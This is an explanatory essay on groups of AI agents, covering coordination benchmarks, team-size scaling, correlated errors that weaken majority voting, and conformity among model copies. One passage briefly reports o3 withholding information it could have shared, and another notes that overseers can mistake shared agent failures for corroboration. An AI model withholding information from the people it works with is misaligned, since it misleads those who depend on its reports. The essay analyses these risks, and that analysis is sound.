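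Outside experts haven't finished checking the proof. OpenAI released a version in Lean, a language that lets software check every logical step, but a person still has to confirm that the code states the right problem. In October 2026, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge reported that the Lean code didn't match the argument in OpenAI's paper. According to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen still thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Mollick wrote in the autumn that the Clay Institute hadn't formally accepted the result but appeared to consider it settled.

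Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports a stronger Navier–Stokes result that Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced on 20 November. It is a separate proof, so it doesn't verify OpenAI's. When the Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why* appeared later that month, nobody outside Alpöge and Buckmaster's team had reported confirming that the code for their proof stated the right problem either.

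Anthropic compared groups of different sizes when it tested Claude Opus 5.5, according to Understanding AI's account of the model's system card. The largest gain came from going from one agent to ten. With two hours to work, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up given more time. In these tests, adding agents beyond the first ten mainly made the work faster.

A paper that Microsoft Research and the University of California, Berkeley released on 17 September found a larger benefit from teams. According to Understanding AI, teams scored higher than single agents on some benchmarks even when the single agents had plenty of time and resources, and one task was finished only by a team. Teams helped most on long tasks where agents could check their progress. One possible reason is that a long task fills a single agent's context window, while a team can spread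 the material over many. Understanding AI leaves open whether the result holds beyond a few examples.

### When agents have to act at the same moment

Mathematicians and programmers can do much of their work separately and combine it later. Other jobs fail unless several group members do the right thing at the right time, so they test coordination more directly.

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) introduces ALEM, a survival game for teams of three. Players gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. Some tasks require two or three players to act on the same target at once, and others require one player to finish a job within a short time after another starts it. By default, the game rewards players individually, but the researchers scored the whole team as a percentage of the maximum reward. The table gives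 results for the hardest setting. Each language-model team consisted of three copies of the same model.

| Team | Ordinary tasks | Joint tasks | Overall |
| :- | :-: | :-: | :-: |
| **Three people (one session)** | 24.4 | 18.9 | 22.1 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 13.8 | 17.5 | 15.4 |
| **Agents trained on the game for a billion steps** | 13.6 | 17.6 | 15.3 |
| **GPT-5.4** | 11.8 | 4.2 | 8.6 |
| **Average of 13 language models** | 5.6 | 6.9 | 6.2 |

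Without any training on the game, Gemini 3.1 Pro did as well on joint tasks as specialised agents that had practised for a billion steps. GPT-5.4 was nearly as good as Gemini at ordinary tasks but scored less than a quarter of Gemini's score on joint ones. How well an agent works alone is therefore a poor guide to how well several copies of it will work together. Both models are older than GPT-5.6 Sol, and newer models that have practised in groups may do better.

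Joint work depended most on messages. When Tessera and colleagues stopped Gemini's agents from communicating, the agents' score fell from 17.5 to 5.3 on joint tasks, but only from 13.8 to 11.6 on ordinary tasks. Although the agents were copies of one model with similar instructions, they still needed messages to agree on a target, divide the work and choose when to act.

Teams of copies had some advantage over mixed teams, as Sotala expected. All six mixed teams scored lower on joint tasks, by a mean of 3.3 percentage points, than their three models' average when each played with copies of itself. But most mixed teams did slightly better on ordinary tasks, and six teams are too few to settle the question.

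In *CollabSim*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) adapted four experiments designed for human teams. They argue that groups of agents often fail because the members can't keep a shared understanding of the task or repair misunderstandings, even when each member has the skill to do its part. They cite earlier work by Cemri and co-authors in support.

In one of their experiments, each agent could make one shape cheaply but received orders for other shapes, so it had to trade. In the standard version, none of the agents running Llama 4 or Qwen3.6 completed all their orders, and only a third of those running GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. Limiting the agents' messages didn't reduce the earnings of the two stronger models. GPT-5.5's agents earned 335 either way, while Claude's earned 335 with limited messages and 285 or 305 in the standard version, depending on their instructions. Agents may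 therefore need to talk a lot when timing matters, as in ALEM, and much less for simple trades. But these agents were earning for themselves, so not all their failures come from coordination problems.

### Comparisons with human teams

Mollick argues that much of management exists because people have their own goals, keep information to themselves and have to spend time and effort communicating. Agents don't compete for promotion or protect their territory, so he expects them to be much easier to organise than people. He says he doesn't know how well they would handle the long, dull work that takes up most of an organisation's time.

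An informal experiment in the building game Minecraft suggests that groups can become bureaucratic without anyone seeking promotion. Researchers gave 50 agents running GPT-6.1 Sol three hours to build a thriving civilisation. The agents abandoned many of their plans after zombies attacked on the first night, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to 'build a thriving civilization'*. Four agents later spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" to use one piece of fertiliser on one block of wheat. The report gives no comparison group, so it shows only that such waste can happen.

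Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, has estimated how much each additional agent contributes. Economists often assume that a group of *n* members produces *n*^*λ* times as much as one member in the same time. If *λ* is 1, ten members do ten times the work. If it is lower, members waste some effort duplicating work, waiting for one another or getting in each other's way. According to Understanding AI, Ord estimates that *λ* is between 0.5 and 0.7 for groups running GPT-5.6 Sol, a range he considers very close to economists' estimates for human teams.

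| Number of agents | Output if *λ* = 0.5 | Output if *λ* = 0.6 | Output if *λ* = 0.7 |
| :- | :-: | :-: | :-: |
| **10** | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| **100** | 10 | 16 | 25 |
| **1,000** | 32 | 63 | 126 |
| **10,000** | 100 | 251 | 631 |

With an exponent of 0.6, a hundred agents do the work of about sixteen. They can finish in an hour what would take one agent about sixteen hours, but they use 100 agent-hours. Doubling the group's output takes about 3.2 times as many agents. This fits Anthropic's results, in which larger groups mainly saved time. But the exponent could rise as training improves, and it may already be higher for the long, checkable tasks on which the Microsoft and Berkeley teams did best.

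Ord's estimate counts against the second premise of the argument for AI agents, that private motives cause most failures of joint work. Suppose 100 people do the work of 16, and so lose the work of 84. If private motives caused at least half of that loss, 100 equally skilled agents without such motives would do the work of at least 58, provided they had no new problems. Their exponent would be at least 0.88, well above Ord's range.

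The premise could still be true if agents lose about as much to poor coordination as they gain from having fewer private motives. Some agents also act as though they had private motives, as o3 did when it withheld information it could have shared at no disadvantage to itself. Part of the loss comes from the work itself, because adding members won't let a group do two steps at once if one needs the result of the other. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* makes a related point about research, where progress depends partly on how much work people can do at the same time. Also, the exponent measures how much work gets done, not how often projects fail or how badly.

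Direct comparisons with people would be better evidence, but the coding and mathematics results compare groups of agents only with fewer agents, or have no comparison. ALEM includes a team of three people who had helped design the game, and they played one session on the easiest setting and one on the hardest. On the hardest, they scored 22.1% overall after only 455 of a possible 10,000 steps, compared with 15.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Nearly all of their lead came from ordinary tasks; on joint tasks, they scored 18.9% and Gemini scored 17.5%. On the easiest setting, they were well ahead on joint tasks too, with 28.3% to Gemini's 18.0%. Two sessions with the game's own designers are weak evidence about people in general.

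## Do AI agents built alike make the same mistakes?

The security review has no software that can pick the best of many attempts, so the company might instead have nine agents judge the same code and accept the majority's verdict. The vote corrects a mistake only if most of the agents avoid it. Agents can make the same mistake without communicating, because they all use the same model to read the same code.

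### When a majority improves on its members

The Marquis de Condorcet worked out in 1785 when a majority is more reliable than the people in it. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) gives the conditions of his *jury theorem*: the voters choose between two answers, each is right more often than not, and they err independently. If *n* voters (an odd number) are each right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

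Σ C(*n*, *k*) *pᵏ*(1 − *p*)*ⁿ*⁻*ᵏ*, summed over *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of *n*. As *n* grows, this probability approaches 1.

Suppose nine agents are each right 80% of the time. If they err independently, the majority is right 98% of the time. Now suppose they err independently only half the time, and the other half they are all right or all wrong together. Each agent is still right 80% of the time, but the majority is right only 89% of the time (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.98), so it fails 11% of the time instead of 2%.

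*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that real copies of a model make correlated errors, even without a common draw, because some questions are harder for that model than others. Suppose the nine agents err independently on any one question, but each is right 95% of the time on four-fifths of the questions and 20% of the time on the rest, which again averages 80%. The majority almost always gets the hard questions wrong, so it is right 80.4% of the time overall, hardly more often than one agent.

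| How the nine agents err | Majority is right | All nine are wrong | Unanimous verdict is right |
| :- | :-: | :-: | :-: |
| **Independently** | 98.0% | 0.00005% | 99.9996% |
| **By one common draw half the time** | 89.0% | 10.0% | 82.4% |
| **Mostly on the same hard questions** | 80.4% | 2.7% | 94.9% |

The last column matters to anyone who relies on the group. Nine matching verdicts are close to proof when errors are independent, but hardly better evidence than one agent's opinion with the common draw. The Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that people who oversee a group of similar agents can mistake a shared failure for corroboration, because the two look the same from outside.

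A common way to measure the loss is the *effective number of independent voters*,

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*),

where *ρ* is the average correlation between two agents' errors. It is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. The average of *n* independent votes varies less as *n* grows, and correlation multiplies its variance by 1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*. Dividing *n* by that factor gives the number of independent voters whose average would vary as much. In the common-draw example *ρ* is 0.5, so the nine agents count as 9/5 = 1.8 voters. Adding more agents can never raise the number above 1/*ρ*, which here is 2.

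The formula describes what happens when errors are averaged, as *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out, so it doesn't predict how accurate a majority will be. In the common-draw example, the majority does about as well as three independent voters, who would be right 89.6% of the time. In the hard-question example, *ρ* is 0.56 and the effective number is 1.6, only slightly lower than in the common-draw example, yet voting barely improves accuracy.

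### Programs written by separate people

Engineers faced this problem decades before language models. In *N-version programming*, separate teams write the same program, and a computer runs every version and accepts the majority's output. The Airbus A310 used a related method, with two programs, to control parts of its wings. N-version programming should be very reliable if separately written versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

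Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. After each version had passed 200 tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random cases. Six versions never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of cases. But two or more versions failed on the same case 1,255 times. Given their individual failure rates, this would have happened only about 126 times if they had failed independently. Eight versions failed together on two of the cases.

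Every common fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so the students' shared classrooms don't explain these faults. In one case, more than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 180 degrees, not only if it is 0. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, as in the hard-question example.

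Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result might not extend to other programs, and that N-version programming could still be useful even if it was less reliable than theory predicted. Some of the method's supporters attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had described it inaccurately.

So people also make the same mistakes without talking to each other. A group of AI agents is at a disadvantage only if its members' errors are more correlated than those of the people it would replace.

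In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. They used 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, and 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. On a million cases, two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. That is 3.7 times the expected number, compared with ten times for the students. The agents were a very mixed group working in three languages, while the students all used one, so the comparison doesn't show that agents are more independent than people. Copies of a single model would probably have had more failures in common.

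Correlated errors make voting less useful, but it still helped here. When Ron and colleagues took every possible group of three programs and let the majority decide, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million cases, and 68% of the groups never failed.

### What the leaderboards show

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models make the same mistake. It covered more than 350 models, mostly using existing answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, Helm, and 42% of the time on another, run by the model-sharing company Hugging Face.

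Some of this agreement is due to chance. A Helm question has three wrong answers, so two models that picked among them at random would agree a third of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have nine wrong answers, and the rate expected by chance is 12.7%. If 0 stands for chance and 100 for perfect agreement, the models score (60 − 33.3)/(100 − 33.3) = 40 on Helm and (42.3 − 12.7)/(100 − 12.7) = 34 on Hugging Face. After this adjustment, the results from the two leaderboards are much closer than the raw percentages are.

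More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. On Helm, accuracy mattered more than having the same developer. If this continues, better models will make fewer mistakes but will catch a smaller share of one another's. Part of the pattern could come from errors in the answer keys, though. When a key is wrong, good models will agree on the right answer, which will be scored as a shared mistake.

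The 60% figure also doesn't measure how often two models miss the same question. If each is right 90% of the time, they might both err on 1% of questions or on 10%, and the figure could be the same. Models that miss the same question don't always choose the same wrong answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 160 questions that all 37 of its models had missed. The share of models that chose the most popular wrong answer ranged from about 23%, roughly what chance would produce, to 100%.

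Voting can produce the right answer even when most agents are wrong, provided their wrong answers differ. If four of nine agents are right and the other five each give a different wrong answer, the right answer gets the most votes, but if those five agree on one wrong answer, that answer wins. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, even though at least one of them answered correctly on 98.4% and the best model alone scored 90.5%.

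People also fall for tempting wrong answers, but none of these figures compares them with models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) does. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine counted as 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent voters. On two similar tasks, they counted as 2.4 and 2.5. By the same measure, human annotators counted as 4.0 to 5.8.

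However, the correct answer in Kohli's data is whatever most of 100 people chose. If most people misread a sentence in the same way, their mistake counts as correct and any model that read it properly counts as wrong. The comparison therefore cannot detect errors that most people share. It does show that the models departed from the majority view on the same items more often than individual people did. When all nine models agreed, they matched that view 91% of the time, whereas nine independent voters with the same accuracy would have matched it nearly every time.

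### The ceiling on combining answers

Besides voting, a company could combine models by sending each question to whichever one seems most likely to answer correctly, or by trying a cheap model first and a better one if the first answer seems uncertain. All these methods, including voting, choose one of the models' answers, so they fail when every model is wrong. If that happens on a share *β* of questions, none of them can be right on more than a share 1 − *β*.

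Chen (2026) measured this ceiling in a company preprint, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*. All 67 models failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems, so *β* was 5.2%. The best single model solved 83.6%, so combining models could add at most 11.2 percentage points. On 63 hard programming problems, all 18 models failed the same five, or 7.9%. These shares rest on few failures and could easily be off by several points.

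Multiple-choice questions hide this kind of joint failure. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Chen found none that every model missed. But when he removed the options from 79 of them and asked for written answers, every model failed the same ten (12.7%). With four options, 52 models guessing independently would all miss a question only about once in three million tries, so at least one nearly always gets it right by luck. A group looking for flaws in a program has no list of options to guess from.

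Chen also proves that *β* can't be calculated from the correlations between pairs of models. Suppose three agents are each wrong half the time, and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0. All three are wrong together 25% of the time if the number of wrong agents is always one or three, but never if it is always zero or two. On the maths problems, a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 models would fail together on 2.1% of problems, less than half the measured rate. A company that wants to know how often all its agents will fail together has to count those failures directly.

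The ceiling applies when agents work separately and the company then picks one of their answers, which is how many checking systems work. Agents that build on one another's work may exceed it by reaching an answer that none of them would have found alone, as the teams that shared notes in Wang and colleagues' experiments seem to have done.

### From test questions to agents

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, measured shared failures in agents that carried out small retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy. Ordinary code scored the results instead of an AI judge, which could have introduced shared errors of its own. In the main experiment, one agent handed its work to another. When both ran the small model Mistral Small 24B, the first failed on 39.4% of tasks and the second on 37.2%. If their failures had been independent, both would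 have failed on 14.6% of tasks, but both failed on 36.3%. On 90% of the tasks where at least one failed, both did.

The handoff could have caused some of this overlap, since the second agent received worse material whenever the first had failed. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore had three agents work on the same task without seeing each other's output. Two copies of the same model still both failed on about 83% of the tasks that at least one of them failed. For two different models, the overlap fell to between 62% and 64%. Whether the two models came from the same company made no reliable difference.

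A company that used one of these copies to check another would catch few of its mistakes. But the figures probably overstate how often better agents would make the same mistakes on longer jobs. The models were small and often failed, their settings allowed little randomness, and each response was limited to about a paragraph. The tasks also came from only six generators, so a model that couldn't do one kind of task would fail on it every time. Two copies that spend hours reviewing a program have many more chances to take different approaches, and these experiments don't show how much that would reduce the overlap in their mistakes.

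### What a mixed group gains and loses

Using different models reduces the overlap in agents' mistakes, because a weakness in one model's training needn't affect another model. Chen found that the correlation between errors was 0.80 for repeated answers from one model and 0.42 for six different models of similar accuracy. By the formula above, nine copies of one model would count as about 1.2 independent voters, and nine different models as only about 2.1.

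The gain in accuracy was even smaller. When each vote combined three answers, different models were right 2.7 percentage points more often than copies, averaged over many ways of splitting the data. On maths problems the gain was 2 points and could have been due to chance.

Mixing models can also reduce accuracy if they aren't equally good. Suppose one is right 90% of the time and two are right 75% of the time. Even if all three err independently, their majority is right 90% of the time, so the two weaker models add nothing. If those two always make the same mistakes, they outvote the better one and the majority is right only 75% of the time. Chen tested every group of three from fifteen models. On average, majority votes were 2 percentage points less accurate than the group's best member on an easier set of questions and 10 points less on a harder one.

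A group that mixes models also gives up some of the shared conventions that help copies coordinate, as when Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 read the same light in opposite ways. But companies may be able to use copies for the work that must fit together, then have an equally good but different model check the finished product. The checker has little need to guess the copies' conventions if it gets a clear description of what the product should do. These experiments didn't test this arrangement, but it would use the different model for checking, where it is most useful for its errors to be independent of the copies' errors.

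### Can copies be made to err differently?

A company might prefer to keep one model and vary something else. Changing the prompt is the cheapest option, but it seems to do little to reduce shared errors. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product descriptions. The correlation between errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, and the 21 combinations together counted as about 2.6 independent voters. Changing the prompt added less independence than changing the model family. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten AI judges counted as 3.5 independent ones, and changing the prompt's style, the model family or the random starting point for training didn't eliminate their shared errors.

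Making a model reason along different paths has had a somewhat larger effect. In *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026), it reduced the correlation by about a fifth on a set of trivia questions. If nine agents started at *ρ* = 0.5, that would raise their effective number from 1.8 to 2.1.

Different information ought to help more, because an agent can't spot a problem in a file it hasn't read. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes three classifiers that ran on the same model and decided whether a speaker at a city council meeting was a member of the public. Each saw different examples or a different stretch of the recording. Separately they were right 84.7%, 85.2% and 86.7% of the time. Their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, one percentage point better than the best single classifier.

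Roles probably work the same way. Telling one copy to think like an attacker and another like an auditor changes only the prompt. If the attacker tries to break into the program while the auditor reads its access records, they will have different evidence. The security company should therefore care more about what each reviewer looks at than about its title. Copies that find different evidence may still draw the same wrong conclusion from it.

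### When identical errors are an advantage

Correlated errors hurt a group whose members must catch one another's mistakes, but they help when every member has to succeed. In the handoff experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, a task counted as done only if both agents did their part. The two copies completed 59.7% of tasks, compared with the 38% expected if their failures had been independent. The handoff itself probably explains some of the difference, since good work from the first agent made the second one's job easier.

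Shared errors can also be easier to fix. If ten copies have the same fault, a developer who corrects the model or its instructions corrects all ten, while ten people with ten different bad habits each need their own training. If each fault takes a day to fix and the developer fixes them one at a time, a group with ten separate faults has ten faulty members on the first day, nine on the second and so on, for a total of 55 days of faulty work. Ten copies with one shared fault are all fixed after the first day, for a total of ten.

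This assumes that someone notices both kinds of fault equally soon. A reviewer with an unusual fault will disagree with the others, which gives people a reason to look. Copies with a shared fault agree, so people may need an outside test or an accident to discover it. In the example, each day of delay adds ten days of faulty work, and the copies lose their advantage if their fault takes more than four and a half extra days to notice.

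Some shared faults come from the specification rather than the model. Ron and colleagues traced many of the joint failures in their experiment to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Rewriting one of those parts could prevent the same mistake in many programs, whoever writes them. Human teams can benefit from this too, but they can't copy a correction from one mind to another.

Correcting the agents helps less when a mistake can't be undone. A company can correct its reviewers and repeat the review before a program is released, but a correction made once the program is in use won't recover stolen data. Deliberate attacks make the problem worse, because an attacker who finds a way to fool one copy may be able to fool all of them before the developer can send out a fix. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025)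 call it *monoculture collapse* when agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs.

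## What does a group lose when nobody objects?

Nine copies that have all overlooked the same flaw can't correct one another by talking. But if one has noticed it, the group can still reach the right verdict, as long as that agent objects and the others take the objection seriously. A group where nobody objects would avoid some quarrels but lose corrections like this one.

### Honeybee scouts

Opposition can be useful even when everyone wants the same thing. In spring, several thousand worker bees leave their hive with the queen and cluster nearby while a few hundred scouts look for a new home. A scout that finds a good site returns and performs a waggle dance, which sends other scouts to inspect the site. The scouts have no conflict of interest over the choice, because the swarm has one queen and must move to one place.

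Seeley, Visscher and colleagues took two honeybee swarms to an island without natural nest sites and gave each a choice of two identical boxes (*Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms*, 2012). They marked scouts from one box with pink paint and scouts from the other with yellow. Scouts often butted a dancing bee with their heads while giving off a short vibration, and after several of these *stop signals* the bee usually stopped dancing. While the swarms were choosing, dancers received 213 signals from scouts that had visited the other box and 24 from scouts that had visited the same one. Once a swarm had chosen and was preparing to fly, scouts no longer singled out dancers that had visited the other box.

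A simple model explains how this opposition helps. Let *a* and *b* be the shares of scouts that support two equally good sites, and *u* the share that support neither. In the model that *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* describes, *a* changes at the rate

φ*u* + κ*ua* − δ*a* − σ*ab*.

Support for a site, *a*, grows as uncommitted scouts, *u*, discover the site (φ*u*) or follow a dancer to it (κ*ua*). It shrinks as supporters lose interest (δ*a*) or give up after signals from supporters of the other site, *b* (σ*ab*). The rate for *b* is the same with *a* and *b* exchanged, so the lead, *a* − *b*, changes at the rate (κ*u* − δ)(*a* − *b*). The lead grows only if κ*u* is greater than δ, which requires enough uncommitted scouts to recruit.

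Without stop signals, σ is 0. If the sites are tied and the numbers have settled, then φ*u* + κ*ua* = δ*a*, so κ*u* is less than δ. Any small lead therefore shrinks, and the swarm stays split. Stop signals remove the same number of supporters from each side, but return them to the uncommitted group. If the signals are frequent enough, this raises κ*u* above δ, and a small lead grows until one site wins. Signals aimed at all dancers alike wouldn't help, because the larger side would silence more of its own. Discover's *How headbutts and dances give bees a hive mind* reports that Seeley's model deadlocked both with no signals and with indiscriminate ones.

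Seeley and colleagues didn't remove the signals from a real swarm, so the deadlock is a prediction. That prediction also concerns sites of equal quality, where either choice would do. The bees are therefore evidence that opposition can help a group with one goal reach a decision, but not that it makes the decision more accurate.

Groups of AI agents can also stall, even when their members have no conflicting interests. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked agents to settle on a number when none had a reason to prefer any particular number. Agreement was unreliable even when every agent was honest, and it became less reliable as groups grew. Most failures were timeouts and stalled discussions.

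### Objections in human groups

The psychologist Solomon Asch described the best-known experiments on conformity in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955). Each participant sat in a group of actors and said aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. In 12 of 18 rounds, the actors all gave the same wrong answer. People judging alone were wrong less than 1% of the time, but participants went along with the actors' wrong answer 36.8% of the time. When one actor gave the right answer, participants went along with the wrong one only about a quarter as often.

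Even a mistaken objection can make it easier for someone else to give the correct answer. In another version, one actor disagreed with the majority by choosing a line that was further from the correct length than the one the majority chose, and participants' errors fell to 9%.

Disagreement also affects which facts a group discusses. Suppose three reviewers must choose between two encryption libraries. All three know library A's three strengths. Library B has four strengths. All three reviewers know one of them, and each reviewer also knows a different one of the other three. Each reviewer therefore counts three strengths for A and two for B and prefers A, but their combined knowledge favors B, four to three. Psychologists call this a *hidden profile*. The group can solve it only if its members discuss the facts that they don't all know.

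In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues gave 135 groups of three a problem of this kind with four job candidates. Groups whose members all initially favoured the same wrong candidate hardly ever found the right one. Groups whose members initially disagreed did better, partly because they discussed the problem more intensely. They did better even if nobody favoured the right candidate at first, and better still if someone did. Ten copies of a model that begin with the same preference may likewise fail to compare what each has read.

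Disagreement can also hurt a team. Carsten De Dreu and Laurie Weingart's *Task Versus Relationship Conflict, Team Performance, and Team Member Satisfaction* (2003) combined earlier studies and found that teams that disagreed more about their work performed worse. The correlation was −0.23, or about 5% of the variation in performance. A later analysis of 116 studies, de Wit, Greer and Jehn's *The Paradox of Intragroup Conflict* (2012), found almost no relationship on average between disagreement about the work and performance. Such disagreement was less harmful when it came without personal hostility. Neither analysis shows that disagreement causes poor performance, since failing teams may argue more.

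AI agents might have an advantage here. An agent with no reputation to protect has no reason to resent an objection or to keep quiet for fear of looking foolish. In principle, a group of such agents could object freely and then get on with the work. Whether they would depends on what agents do when they are in the minority.

### The pull of the majority

In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) measured how strongly ten models follow a majority. *Science Advances* published the study in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*. Every agent began with one of two meaningless options. The researchers then repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it the other agents' current choices, and asked it to choose again. The agents weren't instructed to agree and had no memory of earlier rounds.

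Let *m* be the share of agents holding the first option minus the share holding the second. For nearly every model, the probability that an agent chose the first option was close to

½[1 + tanh(*Fm*)],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. De Marzo and colleagues call *F* the *majority force*. If 30 of 50 agents hold the first option, *m* is 0.2. With *F* = 1, the next agent picks that option about 60% of the time, so the majority tends to stay the same size. With *F* = 3, it does so 77% of the time, and the majority grows.

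Complete agreement is harder to keep in a large group. When everyone holds the same option, an agent with *F* = 3 still picks a different one about 0.25% of the time. If every agent chooses once, an average of 0.12 agents will do this in a group of 50, and about 2.5 in a group of 1,000. For most models, *F* also fell as the group grew. De Marzo and colleagues estimated that agreement becomes impractical beyond about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet hadn't reached its limit at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested.

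These limits come from older models, and the time 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents took to agree was measured in a single run. De Marzo and colleagues compare the limits with the figure of about 200 people often given for informal human groups. ScienceAlert points out that the human figure is debated and that people coordinate through relationships, language and institutions, which were all absent from the experiment.

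Following the majority works for choosing between two file formats, because either will do and nobody needs to lead, but it becomes a problem when only one answer is right. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, describes a follow-up preprint in which researchers gave AI models a version of Asch's conformity test. The models were always right when they answered alone, but began to give wrong answers when the prompt said a group had chosen those answers. They conformed more to "scientists" or "judges" than to "kids" or "chatbots". AI models can therefore conform even though they have no reputation to lose.

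Giving way to a majority can be reasonable. Suppose you are one of nine reviewers judging whether a flaw is serious, and the other eight disagree with you. Each reviewer is right 80% of the time, and half of the flaws are serious. If all nine err independently, the chance that you are right is about 1 in 16,000. If the other eight always make the same mistakes, they count as one reviewer, and the chance is 50%. An agent should therefore give much less weight to eight agreeing copies than to eight people who judged the flaw separately.

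In a second preprint that Dolan describes, a few agents that stubbornly held one position could win over a whole group. The other agents kept that position after the researchers removed the stubborn ones.

The size of a group can also change what its members agree on. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied copies of one model that met in random pairs. Each copy chose one of two words, gained points if its partner chose the same one, and remembered its last five meetings. The researchers tested four models on eleven word pairs, mostly in simulations based on each model's measured probability of choosing each word.

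A single agent's preference did not reliably predict the group's choice. The four models had nearly the same leanings between "her" and "his" when they chose alone, but groups of Qwen or Phi agents settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o or Llama agents settled on "his". With another pair of words, a single Llama agent preferred one, but groups of six or more settled on the other. An agent's reaction to a failed match is a separate tendency from its first choice, and can outweigh that choice once agents start interacting.

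Larger groups were also more predictable. On one pair of words, groups of GPT-4o agents settled on the same word in 60% of runs with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with 100 and all runs with 1,000. Neither word was better, so this consistency isn't evidence of accuracy. In the security review, a leaning too weak to notice in one agent could therefore decide the verdict of a group of 1,000.

### How agents with one goal form opposing camps

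In *Flag Game*, Pavlova and Tanaka (2026) showed each agent a small piece of a hidden flag and asked it to name the country. In the main experiment, agents running GPT-4o talked in random pairs. The share of agents that ended up with the right country was highest in groups of 16 and lower in bigger groups.

Small groups more often agreed on a wrong country, while large groups more often split between the right country and a plausible rival. In one example, four agents didn't have enough evidence, 16 correctly agreed on France, and 64 split between France and Peru.

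Pavlova and Tanaka explain the split with a model in which an agent that sees a clear piece of the flag keeps its answer whatever it hears, while agents with unclear pieces copy others. Suppose 20% of pieces point clearly to the right country and 2% point clearly to the rival.

| Agents | Chance that at least one has clear evidence for the right country | Chance that at least one has clear evidence for the rival |
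| :- | :-: | :-: |
| **4** | 59% | 8% |
| **16** | 97% | 28% |
| **64** | Almost 100% | 73% |

A group of 16 usually has at least one agent that knows the answer and none that are firmly misled, while a group of 64 usually has both kinds, and neither can persuade the other. This explains why the agents split into camps. To explain why average accuracy falls, Pavlova and Tanaka need a further assumption about which messages the undecided agents accept.

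The agents ran the same model and were all trying to identify the same flag, but they split into two camps. Neither camp had its own aims, as a faction would, yet the group was just as divided. Removing private motives therefore wouldn't have prevented the split. Pavlova and Tanaka argue that such a split can be less dangerous than agreement on a wrong answer, because some members still hold the right one.

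Members with clear evidence have less influence as the group grows. When the researchers gave an eighth of the agents a piece that clearly identified the flag, accuracy rose by about 40 percentage points in groups of eight but only 17 in groups of 128. In a separate test, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 kept an answer that their own piece of the flag proved right, but Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned it as contrary reports built up in its memory.

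### Averaging away the expert

An objector with the best evidence in the group may still change the verdict only a little. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026), teams of four agents ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the moon. One agent received NASA's reasoning about every item. The researchers measured error by adding up how far each item was from its place in NASA's ranking.

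When the other agents knew which one was the expert, the team's error was 82% larger than the expert's own. On a similar task about a shipwreck, it was 59% larger. Telling the teams who the expert was didn't improve either result. In earlier studies that Pappu and colleagues cite, human teams matched their expert once they knew who it was.

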